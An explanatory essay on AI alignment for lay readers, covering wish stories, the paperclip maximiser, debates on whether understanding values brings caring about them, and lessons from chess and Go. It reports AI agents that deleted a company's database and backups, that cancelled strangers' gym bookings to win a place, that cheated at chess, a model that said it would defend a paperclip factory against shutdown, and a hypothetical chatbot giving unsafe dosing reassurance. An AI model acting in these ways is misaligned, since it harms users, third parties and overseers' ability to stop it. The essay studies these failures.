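King Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold. His bread, his wine and his daughter all do. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay from September 2026, point out that the gods gave him exactly what he asked for. But he couldn't list in advance all the exceptions he would have wanted. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, AI researchers use the name "King Midas problem", which it credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for the difficulty of stating human values in a form that AI can use.

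In W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story "The Monkey's Paw", a harmless wish is granted by terrible means. An elderly couple use a mummified paw to wish for £200. The next day a man from their son's employer tells them that their son has died in the factory's machinery and that the firm is offering them £200 in compensation. Midas would have starved however his wish came true, but the couple would have had nothing to regret if a distant cousin had left them the money.

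An explainer needs both kinds of story, because an AI system could have a goal that nobody should want it to achieve, or it could pursue a sensible goal in a dreadful way. A listener who hears only about Midas may conclude that people just need to choose their wishes more wisely. But in the story of the paw, a holy man cast the spell to teach people not to meddle with fate. Because somebody intended the wishes to go wrong, a listener like Harket's father may again start looking for the villain.

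Genies usually grant three wishes, and the wisher often uses the last one to undo the other two. *The Genie in the Bottle*, a draft introduction to AI risk for lay readers, draws on this pattern but warns that with AI we may get only one wish.

### The burning building

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* tells a wish story in which the genie has no mind. A fire has trapped an elderly woman in a building. Her child, who uses a wheelchair and can't go in, has a device called an Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so that outcome ends up happening in some physically possible way.

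The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. Suppose time has a 99 per cent chance of resetting if a fair coin lands heads and a 1 per cent chance if it lands tails. The final outcome is then 99 times as likely to be tails as heads.

The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother to let the device's scanners pick out her body. The user then makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body into the sky and quickly away from the centre.

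The pump has an emergency Regret Button, which is meant to rule out outcomes the user would hate. Time almost always resets in any future where the user presses it. But a future in which a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button still scores well, because the button was never pressed.

If the user rules out explosions beforehand, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could forbid that too, and keep adding exceptions. Yudkowsky explains that the first wish sounded safe because a person asked to rescue someone from a fire would never think of blowing up the building, so the wisher doesn't think to forbid it.

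Even a wish for her to get out alive leaves out much of what her child wants. The child also wants her unburnt and not traumatised, would accept the death of the family dog but would rather avoid it, and would not trade a stranger's life for hers. Yudkowsky adds more questions of this kind, such as whether saving her would be worth losing every copy of a Bach fugue, and concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A safe genie would have to share the wisher's values, and the wisher would then hardly need to say anything.

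The explosion is less inevitable than the story makes it seem. Suppose that without the pump, there is a one in ten chance that a firefighter carries the mother 50 metres away, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 200 metres. The rescue is then 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the pump keeps the 200-metre future four times as often as the 50-metre one, the rescue is still 25,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely only if the pump favours it by a factor of more than 100,000. So the same badly worded wish may do little harm with a weak device but kill somebody with a strong one. This is one reason people can't assume that the vague requests they get by with every day would be safe with a much more powerful system.

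### What the goal leaves out

Russell has described the general problem. When a system chooses values for *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result.

A hypothetical system manages 100 units of water on a farm. It can send water to the wheat fields or leave it in the river, and its objective is to make the harvest as large as possible.

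| Water sent to the fields | Water left in the river | Wheat (tonnes) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 40 | 84 |
| 80 | 20 | 96 |
| 90 | 10 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The system sends all the water to the fields. The last ten units add only one tonne of wheat and leave the river dry, but the river isn't part of the objective, so any gain in wheat is enough to justify using them.

Suppose the designers notice the dead fish and add half a tonne to the score for each unit left in the river. The four totals become 104, 106, 104 and 100, so the system leaves 20 units. If they undervalue the river and add only a quarter of a tonne, the totals are 94, 101, 101.5 and 100, and it still leaves 10. Here even a poor estimate of the river's value is much better than none. But the designers had to think of the river first, and the correction doesn't address anything else they forgot, such as the fertiliser running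 into the village well.

An objective endangers the things it leaves out if they compete with it for water, land, money or time. The colour of the tractor is left out too, but the system gains nothing by changing it, because repainting the tractor wouldn't grow more wheat. A farm system affects only a few of the things that do compete. The fear about a superintelligent system is that it would affect far more, because almost everything people value uses some resource that it could put to another purpose.

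People can behave similarly when somebody measures their work. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* compares the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Teachers judged by exam results teach to the test, and scientists judged by publication counts split their findings into thin papers. But most teachers also care about their pupils, which limits how far they will go for a higher average. The same paper cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought achieving a goal meant keeping many connected quantities within acceptable limits rather than pushing one as high as possible.

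### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known wish story about AI is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would outplan anyone who tried to stop it and eventually turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

He was illustrating both the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The second is the claim that very different final goals tend to call for the same means, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. Paperclips are a useful example because they are a silly goal. If the system wanted conquest, listeners would blame the disaster on that desire. Nobody thinks paperclips are evil, so the harm has to come from the system's great skill and its lack of any other concern.

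Many people instead think the paperclip story is about a stupid machine that destroys the world because it misunderstood a request for paperclips. People who explain AI risk have encouraged this reading. *Value is complex and fragile*, which retells the burning building story for general readers, says that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do". Its example is a cake recipe that would have to forbid squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. This suggests to readers that the machine's problem is ignorance.

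Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 to correct that impression. He writes that his point in the burning building story was how much information human values contain, and that the story is not about an AI. He considers this relevant to what designers would have to make a superintelligence want, not to what it could understand. By then the story had reached a wider audience through an animated version on YouTube, Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023).

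Others take the paperclip maximiser as a story about a careless order, in which a factory manager typed "as many as possible" when he should have asked for ten thousand. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different story, in which the designers aim at some quite different goal, but the system ends up with an arbitrary one of its own that happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. Nobody in this version asked for paperclips, so a more careful order would not have prevented the disaster. A listener who knows only the factory version will keep suggesting better orders.

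A system told to make people happy falls between these examples. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building AI to maximise human happiness, and Yudkowsky asked how it would measure success. If it counted smiling faces, it could do best by filling the universe with microscopic smileys. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reports the reply from Hibbard and others that confusing happiness with smileys is hardly a sign of superintelligence.

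### "It would know what we meant"

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes that reply more general in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 essay. He traces the worry back to Wiener, who alluded to the monkey's paw, the genie and King Midas, and calls the modern versions "self-refuting". They require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In his view, intelligence consists of choosing well between conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends, so engineers could not build an intelligent AI and forget to include these abilities.

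Pinker makes a good point about testing, since companies do test AI systems and would catch many of the sillier failures before putting a system in charge of anything important. But testing can itself do harm, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Engineers also have to know what to test for, and the person in the burning-building story never thought of explosions.

His point about understanding is weaker. Like the teenager told to clear the bedroom floor, a system could work out what people want and still not be motivated to do it. Pinker draws a similar distinction earlier in the essay, where he argues that a superintelligent robot wouldn't automatically want to take over the world: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, such a robot wouldn't automatically want to do what people meant.

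In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls learning to program on a machine with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When she typed it after an error, the machine tried to guess what she had been attempting, and it was right surprisingly often. She sees aligning AI with human intentions as a larger version of the same problem. But she doubts the usual picture of a machine that surpasses people at every mental task, yet lacks common sense and has no goal until somebody inserts one. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this picture, because human intelligence is bound up with our goals, values and culture. She expects a generally intelligent AI to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

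If Mitchell is right, the wish stories are misleading because designers can't simply insert a goal into an intelligent machine. That isn't obviously reassuring, since they couldn't insert a good goal either, and the machine might develop bad ones through its upbringing. Mitchell doesn't claim that such a machine would be safe, only that we can't properly define the problem without a better science of intelligence.

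A 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", gave its name to the standard reply to the claim that a clever system would know what we meant. Suppose designers write an AI's goal while the AI is still weak, and the goal contains mistakes because they don't fully understand human values. The AI then improves until it understands those values better than they do. In a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger explains that the designers' original understanding still determines what the AI does. They might try telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough, but they would have to code that instruction too, and "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean".

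Suppose, for example, that the stamp planner's table had another column predicting how its owner would feel about each plan. If the score still counted only stamps, the planner would choose the same plan as before, even if the predictions were perfectly accurate. It might even use the column to work out when its owner was likely to interfere.

Barnett observes that people often misunderstand the title of Bensinger's essay, "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care". The genie does obey, in that it pursues exactly the goal it was given, but it doesn't care about the intention behind that goal.

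Bensinger's reply shows that a system can understand a wish without being motivated to do what the wisher meant, but not that this will usually happen. It also assumes that designers have to set the machine's goal before it can understand what they mean, which language models have made doubtful.

### What language models changed

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that developers start by training language models on human writing, so the models need to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. It accepts that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but counts the early understanding as a reason to question the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

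In October 2023, some months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett asked whether models like this should have changed MIRI's views. He thought the two sides were talking past each other. Critics said that the burning building had made common sense look very hard to give a machine, and that GPT-4 had it. MIRI's defenders replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett separates three tasks:

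- **Understanding:** the system knows what people value.
- **Specification:** people have something they can consult that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones.
- **Motivation:** the system tries to bring about the good outcomes.

A system that understands what people value doesn't necessarily give us a way to specify those values, because it might lie about them or refuse to answer. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He argues that MIRI did expect it to be hard to specify those values and to make machines care about them, and that GPT-4 had made a good start on specification. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

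Barnett has good evidence for his account of what MIRI thought. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky denied that MIRI ever thought a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values, but Barnett had already said that he wasn't accusing them of this.

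MIRI had also anticipated the way around this problem that language models would later offer. In a 2017 technical agenda, quoted in Barnett's post, MIRI observed that nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but people can build a system that learns to do it from examples. MIRI suggested that machines might learn human values in the same way. Barnett concludes that the complexity of values is a reason to have machines learn them rather than write them down by hand, but says little about how difficult the learning will be.

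GPT-4's judgement could be good enough for giving advice but not as the target of a very powerful search. Suppose a model judges plans as well as a sensible person, but one plan in a million is a disaster that it rates as wonderful. Someone who asks it about ten plans will almost certainly not encounter one. A system that searches a billion plans for the highest-rated one will have about a thousand of these disasters to choose from, and may well pick one. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, since the burning-building essay asked only for the judgements its reader would make. That is a fair reading of the essay, but judgement that is adequate for its reader may not be reliable enough for a search through a billion plans.

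Early models also missed things an ordinary person would have noticed. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The models gave correct textbook answers when asked directly about values such as dignity, but nearly always failed to bring those values up in scenarios that only implied them. Newer models may do better, but the failure matters because most wishes depend on values the wisher hasn't mentioned.

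*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further than Barnett, arguing on computational as well as biological grounds that intelligence can't be separated from values. If a chatbot chose each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers, far too many for any computer to evaluate. A real system therefore needs a sense of what is relevant, and language models absorb theirs from human writing, along with human values. The argument is less effective against a stamp-collecting AI that ignores most options because they won't lead to more stamps. That AI would also have a sense of relevance, but people would be relevant to it mainly as suppliers or obstacles.

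### A test built from science fiction

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) compared a language model's judgements with the decisions of fictional machines in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a model recall moments in 824 works, mostly science fiction, where an AI or robot made an important choice. For each moment, the model wrote a question, the choice the machine had made and some alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. Human raters judged the answers to 51 questions, drawn from six works that included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which three raters agreed completely.

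| Source of the judgements | Agreement with the raters |
|---|---:|
| The machines in the original works | 21.2% |
| Random answers | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a revised version of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 95.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told to swap good and bad | 23.3% |

Part of the improvement with Asimov's laws may come from giving the model an easier question. The model had to judge only whether an answer broke a rule, which is usually easier than judging whether the answer was desirable, as it had to do without the rules.

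The paperclip question describes an AI that is already considering people as raw material. A Gemini model given a set of written rules agreed with the raters on all seven answers, and rejected the two that put paperclips above everything else. The researchers also tried to persuade the model, with and without the rules, to approve of taking over the world's economy. It never did, even in versions where the AI's owner claimed that humanity would die out without unlimited paperclips.

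Sermanet and colleagues argue that an AI that makes trivial mistakes about its instructions may be powerful in some narrow field but is unlikely to be powerful across many. They call this conclusion the Paperclip Paradox and think it casts doubt on the orthogonality thesis, which they take to allow for a superintelligence without common sense.

These results are good evidence against the story of the stupid machine. Gemini 1.5 Pro was far from superintelligent, yet it could already identify turning the world into paperclips as something nobody wants. But the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and a paperclip maximiser could use excellent common sense to get more paperclips. The model in the experiment was grading multiple-choice answers, not running a factory or making paperclips.

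The last row of the table fits Bensinger's reply rather well. A model that didn't know the right answers would have agreed with the raters about half the time. When told to swap good and bad, this model agreed only 23.3 per cent of the time, so it must usually have known the right answer and given the other one. This shows that the same understanding can produce opposite judgements, though not that the model had bad goals of its own, since it was following an instruction.

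Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have known the stories too well, and say it is unclear whether the results would extend to unfamiliar situations. They add that answers on which everyone agrees are probably the easier ones, and that three raters are too few to represent human values. A model that knows the stories can also play the dangerous AI if prompted to. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that a model was asked for a plan to make many paperclips and told to think like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent". It proposed a huge automated factory and said that it would defend the factory against attempts to shut down production. The researchers linked this answer to passages in the model's training data, including one that used paperclips as an example of how far an AI's values might be from our own.

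### Genies that can act

Schneier and Raghavan apply the genie story to AI agents, which can browse the web, send email, move money and run code for their users. They begin with three incidents from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. In April, an agent doing routine work for a company ran into a problem and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all its backups. A report in August described an agent that had got somebody into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

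They write that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas agents increasingly fail by continuing to do things nobody wants. They propose a measure, the "genie coefficient", of how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant.

In the analogy, a genie grants a wish exactly as worded. This part fits less well now, because chatbots can usually work out what people mean. The story of Midas is also a poor match for the gym class, because the user wanted a place, got one, and would presumably have been happy with it if somebody else had dropped out. The story of the monkey's paw, without the spell, is much closer, since the only problem was how the agent got the result. The deleted database resembles neither story. Deleting it achieved nothing that anyone had wished for, and it may simply have been a mistake.

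Schneier and Raghavan think such failures happen because AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. That may be part of the explanation, but the agent that cancelled the reservations might well have said, if asked, that cancelling them was wrong. Their account of the incident doesn't show whether it would have, and the genie coefficient would be high in either case. A more capable model would probably help if the agent misunderstood what people wanted, but it could make things worse if the agent understood and pursued the booking regardless, because it would find more ways to get one.

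One reader of their essay suggested telling the AI not to do anything that no reasonable person would want. The Outcome Pump couldn't take such an instruction, and Yudkowsky thought that only a genie that shared the wisher's values could be trusted with a wish like that. Anyone can now type the instruction into a chatbot, which will have a fair idea of what it means. But giving an agent the instruction doesn't ensure that it will comply when someone else's reservation is all that keeps its user out of the class.

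## Chess and Go: skill without human purposes

Chess and Go programs are harder to dismiss as fiction than genies or paperclip maximisers, because they exist and have beaten the best human players in public. Explainers use them to show that people can foresee a result without foreseeing the steps, that a machine can find something its makers didn't know, and that great skill can serve a goal with no meaning outside a game. Explainers often combine these points in one anecdote, but each answers a different doubt.

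### Knowing who will win

Talk of nanobots, which helped put Harket's project group off the whole subject, often starts when a listener asks exactly how a machine would defeat humanity. Any specific answer sounds far-fetched, but it sounds evasive not to give one. Chess shows why someone might be confident about the result without being able to describe the method.

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts how they will do against each other. If a player's opponent has a rating *D* points higher, the player's expected score per game is

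*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's advantage by ten.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's advantage | Weaker player's expected score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,500 | about 5,600 to 1 | 0.0002 |

The last row could compare a good club player rated 2,000 with a chess program, or engine, rated 3,500. The club player can expect about one draw in 2,800 games and no wins. The exact figure is uncertain because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and the rating formula is less reliable across such a wide gap. But even if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the club player would still lose almost every game. Nobody can say in advance which moves the engine will play, including the people who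 programmed it.

Yudkowsky discusses this kind of prediction in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better player than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. His belief is about how the game will end. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of town.

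A chess player cannot always predict the moves of a better player. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves themselves.

A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but about half of many tosses will be heads, even though the coin isn't intelligent. Commenters under *Belief in Intelligence* on LessWrong raise similar questions about gravity and pinball machines. The difference is that an intelligent agent works around obstacles. A friend who finds a road closed takes another one, but if someone secretly turned twenty tails into heads, later tosses wouldn't make up for it. Similarly, a ball that rolls into a dip on its way downhill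 stays there.

Yudkowsky's prediction that his friend will get him to the airport on time depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. Explainers who apply this argument to AI have trouble with the first condition, since they worry that nobody may know what the system wants. They can still say that if it needs something people also need, and is far better at getting things, it will probably get it. But chess doesn't show that such a conflict will arise, because its rules make the players opponents. Yudkowsky's friend is a skilled driver who is on his side.

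The argument also depends on a large gap in skill. *Chess and Informatics* reports that Deep Blue won its 1997 match by 3.5 points to 2.5. Taken at face value, that score corresponds to a rating gap of only about 60 points, which would have made a forecast of the winner little better than a guess. An explainer who says that people would certainly lose to a superintelligent machine is therefore assuming a much larger gap, more like the one a club player faces.

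Some listeners object that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so no machine could have more of it. Tessa, a character in the story "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect", which apriiori (2025) quotes in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, answers a similar objection about chess. She agrees that a single Elo scale simplifies many small differences in skill, which mostly but not entirely favor the same player across the positions two players are likely to reach. A weaker player might handle certain endgames better and still lose nearly every match. Her answer works for chess because all those skills contribute to one result. It is less clear that skill at chemistry, persuasion and running a company would go together as closely.

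### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many for any computer to examine them all. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) describes how DeepMind, the Google AI company he leads, trained a program called AlphaGo to play. It first learned from human experts' games which moves were plausible. Then it played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and the training strengthened whatever had led to wins. During a match, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, one part of the program proposed moves, another predicted the winner, and a search looked ahead.

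In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Lee recalls in Google's *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory. He lost the first game. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a black stone elsewhere, just beneath a single white one. *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (Tsai, 2016) quotes journalist Cade Metz's report that Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply, about an eighth of his two hours for the game.

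Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. But Hassabis (2016) writes in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, his log of the match, that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. He quotes Michael Redmond, a professional player and English-language commentator, describing "a beautiful, innovative game". Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until he saw this move and decided that AlphaGo was creative.

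Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. According to Google Arts & Culture, this number came from AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is the program's estimate of what humans would play, not a count of recorded games. It also doesn't measure how good the move was, since a program that chose its moves at random would often play moves humans rarely choose, and it would lose.

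The story is a good answer to people who think a computer can only produce what its programmers put in. DeepMind's engineers wrote the training procedure, but they didn't supply move 37, just as Samuel didn't supply his draughts program's best moves. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value by playing itself. Because chance affects which moves a program tries in training, a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have discovered it.

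Retellings that end with AlphaGo's victory leave out the fourth game, three days later, when Lee played a 78th move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move and lost the game. People can find such moves too, and a machine that has just amazed the experts can still be beaten. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

Move 37 was also a new strategy, but it helped AlphaGo win, which is what DeepMind wanted. Hassabis makes a similar distinction when he writes that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it. The surprise was pleasant partly because no legal move in Go can hurt anyone. An explainer who uses move 37 to illustrate a danger has to add that a machine acting in the world might find equally unexpected means that nobody thought to forbid.

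To explain how a program could find something in a few months that people had missed in more than 2,500 years of play, Dahlgren, in *Understanding the AI alignment problem*, suggests imagining a Go student who has memorised every textbook and every professional game. He never sleeps, thinks very fast and plays about 1.5 million games a day against himself, or about 17 a second. Someone who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000 games, which the student would finish in an hour and a half.

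Dahlgren says the comparison to a hard-working student made an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in AI abilities, seem more plausible and less like science fiction. It helps listeners see how a machine without any special genius could overtake the people it learned from. It is less useful for explaining strange goals, because a student who works that hard sounds admirable, and listeners will probably assume that he loves the game or hopes to become famous. They may then assume the machine has the same human motives, though AlphaGo became skilled without them.

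### A player that wants only to win

AlphaGo sometimes made moves that seemed to give points away, which puzzled the commentators. Irpan (2016), blogging during the match, admitted that he knew nothing about Go but thought he could explain these moves. A game-playing AI, he wrote, tries to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

If one move gave an 80 per cent chance of winning, usually by twenty points, and another gave 85 per cent, usually by half a point, AlphaGo would choose the second. A human player might agree that this is correct and still be tempted by the larger win. People also play for pleasure, reputation or money. None of these affected AlphaGo's choice of moves in Seoul, including the million-dollar winner's prize, which DeepMind gave to charity.

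AlphaGo is the most useful example for a listener who expects great intelligence to bring sensible interests. It beat one of the best players in history at a game people have played for thousands of years, and it had no goal beyond winning. A listener might correctly object that winning at Go is a human goal and that DeepMind chose it. AlphaGo shows that a very skilled system can pursue a goal with no value outside the game, but it isn't evidence that training will produce a goal nobody chose.

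Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, mention chess computers as an illustration of the orthogonality thesis, because programs of very different strength all have the same goal. This illustrates only half of the thesis, because the goal never varies. AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors, helps to illustrate the other half. Starting with only the rules, it taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, so one learning method could serve three goals. But each goal was to win a board game, which is a long way from the thesis's "more or less any" goal.

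Müller and Cannon also invented AlphaGo+++, the superintelligent Go player that Häggström uses in his reply to them. They complain that people who worry about AI imagine the player killing all humans to improve its chances of winning, but never imagine it thinking that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than Go.

Häggström replies that the complaint confuses considering a claim with accepting it. A superintelligent player could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but it might not conclude that it would be, because greater intelligence also means accepting fewer false statements. For example, it would be less likely than we are to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", which is the only measure this player has, then killing everyone while leaving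 the number of wins unchanged has a value of exactly zero and so is not bad.

This answer depends on defining "bad" relative to the player's own goal, and Häggström admits that someone who believes in objective moral truths could reject that definition. Müller and Cannon also give two human examples to support their view that a machine able to look beyond the board could question its goal. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. A general may give up a battle to win the war.

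Their examples fit Häggström's account better than they seem to. The adult lets the child win because the adult cares about the child. The general gives up the battle because the war matters more to her. Each sets aside a narrower goal for the sake of a wider one, and the imaginary Go player has no wider goal. Müller and Cannon could reply that some generals also come to doubt the war, which is harder to explain as a change of means. Go programs can't show whether a machine would do the same, because that depends on how the machine's goals work.

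### The edge of the board

AlphaGo+++ is a hypothetical program. Müller and Cannon point out that an actual chess program has no information about the rest of the world, or even about what the pieces look like, and ask how it could ever get beyond its digital board of 64 squares. In a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a computer told to maximise its chess performance works out that it needs more computing power and a secure electricity supply. Explainers who begin with AlphaGo and end with a program that seizes power stations should say that they have moved from a real machine to an imaginary one.

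Arbital points out that a beginner playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program can only choose among legal moves. It also has no goals beyond the game, so it would keep searching for the best move even if someone were about to unplug it.

A listener can reasonably find this comforting, and the same would be true of other AI systems if they were confined in the same way. But an agent that can send email and spend money has far more options, and nobody has listed which ones are permitted.

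The goal would also become harder to state. On the board, winning at Go means having the higher score after the last move, or the opponent resigning. But a referee might also award the game to the machine if the opponent took a bribe, died, or missed the game because someone cancelled their train. DeepMind never had to decide whether these should count as wins, because AlphaGo could do nothing to bring them about. Some language models have since cheated at chess, so the question isn't purely theoretical.

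Many sceptics accept what explainers say about chess and Go but deny that it has much to do with general power. History gives them some support. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet by 4.5 points to 1.5. Deep Blue beat the world champion 19 years after Levy won, and it could still only play chess. After the match in Seoul, Google itself said that machines were "still a long way" from being able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks.

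Hassabis has always seen games differently. He told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that they are "a microcosm of something important in real life", and he lists the results of applying AlphaGo's approach to other problems. AlphaProof, which uses AlphaZero's learning and search methods to prove mathematical statements, worked with a geometry program to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, reached gold-medal standard with an approach that AlphaGo inspired. Hassabis has an interest in presenting his company's history as steady progress, but these are achievements outside games, and Gemini can also write essays and computer programs.

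So the sceptics are right about AlphaGo, but their case is weaker for the methods behind it. Those methods work best where a program can practise quickly and the result is clear. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost as easily as it can count points on a Go board, so a program can learn from millions of attempts at proofs, but it can't start 1.5 million companies a day and see which survive. An explainer who uses the tireless student to argue that AI will soon be good at everything has to say what would replace the practice games.

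### Listeners who play neither game

A newcomer who has never played chess or Go can still follow most of this. Yudkowsky says he is too weak a chess player to tell a world champion's moves from a lesser grandmaster's, and Irpan didn't know Go at all. The drive to the airport and the tennis example illustrate the point about prediction without board games. Most people know they would lose to a tennis professional, but couldn't say where a single serve would land.

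Letting a child win is just as familiar, from card games if not from chess. The explainer can ask why an adult does it, and then what a machine built only to win would do. The listener has to notice that the machine isn't being cruel when it beats the child, because the child's feelings don't affect its choice of moves.

Move 37 is harder for newcomers to appreciate. Someone who doesn't play Go sees a black dot on a grid and has to take the experts' word that the move was extraordinary. An explainer can describe the commentators' mistake and the champion's long silence, but these only show that people were surprised, without explaining why. Some listeners will also share Lee's earlier view that AlphaGo merely calculates. They may conclude that it calculated very well, which is true and doesn't harm the argument, provided they also see that nobody had worked out the answer beforehand.

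## Where the picture of a programmed machine misleads

Nobody at DeepMind could have found move 37 by reading AlphaGo's code, or prevented it by deleting a line. A chatbot's faults can't be found or removed that way either, which surprises people who are used to ordinary software. When they hear that an AI system has behaved badly, they ask why somebody doesn't just find the mistake and correct it, and they expect next year's version to contain fewer mistakes.

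### Two faults at a pharmacy

A pharmacy might run two pieces of software. One is a conventional program that calculates children's doses from their weight, and it gives the wrong dose when staff enter pounds. A programmer finds the line that assumes kilograms, corrects it and adds a check that runs before every later release. The other is a chatbot that answers customers' questions. It normally tells them to keep to the dose on the packet, but sometimes, when a customer sounds desperate, it agrees that two more tablets won't hurt.

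Someone who read every line of the chatbot's code would find nothing about tablets. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and the advice depends on billions of numbers that training has set.

The habit presumably comes from the training data, but there is far too much of that for anyone to read. FineWeb, a public collection of text for training language models, contains about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 80,000 years to finish it. Probably no single document is responsible, either. The chatbot may have picked up the habit from thousands of conversations in which one person reassures another, nearly all of them harmless. Researchers can sometimes link an answer to particular passages, as they did with the model that planned a paperclip factory, and others try to work out what the numbers represent. So far this takes a lot of work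 and gives only partial explanations, whereas the programmer could point to the line about kilograms.

The chatbot's developer will therefore usually train it further, on examples of desperate customers getting the right advice, and then test it. Suppose it passes a thousand tests. Even if the tests were a random sample of what customers ask, the bad advice could still turn up in about three conversations per thousand, because a chatbot that fails that often has a 5 per cent chance of passing all thousand tests. Over a million conversations, that would be 3,000 bad answers. Real customers also misspell words or write in Welsh, and a small change in wording can change a chatbot's answer. The developer can't easily tell whether the habit has gone or has only stopped appearing in conversations like those in the tests.

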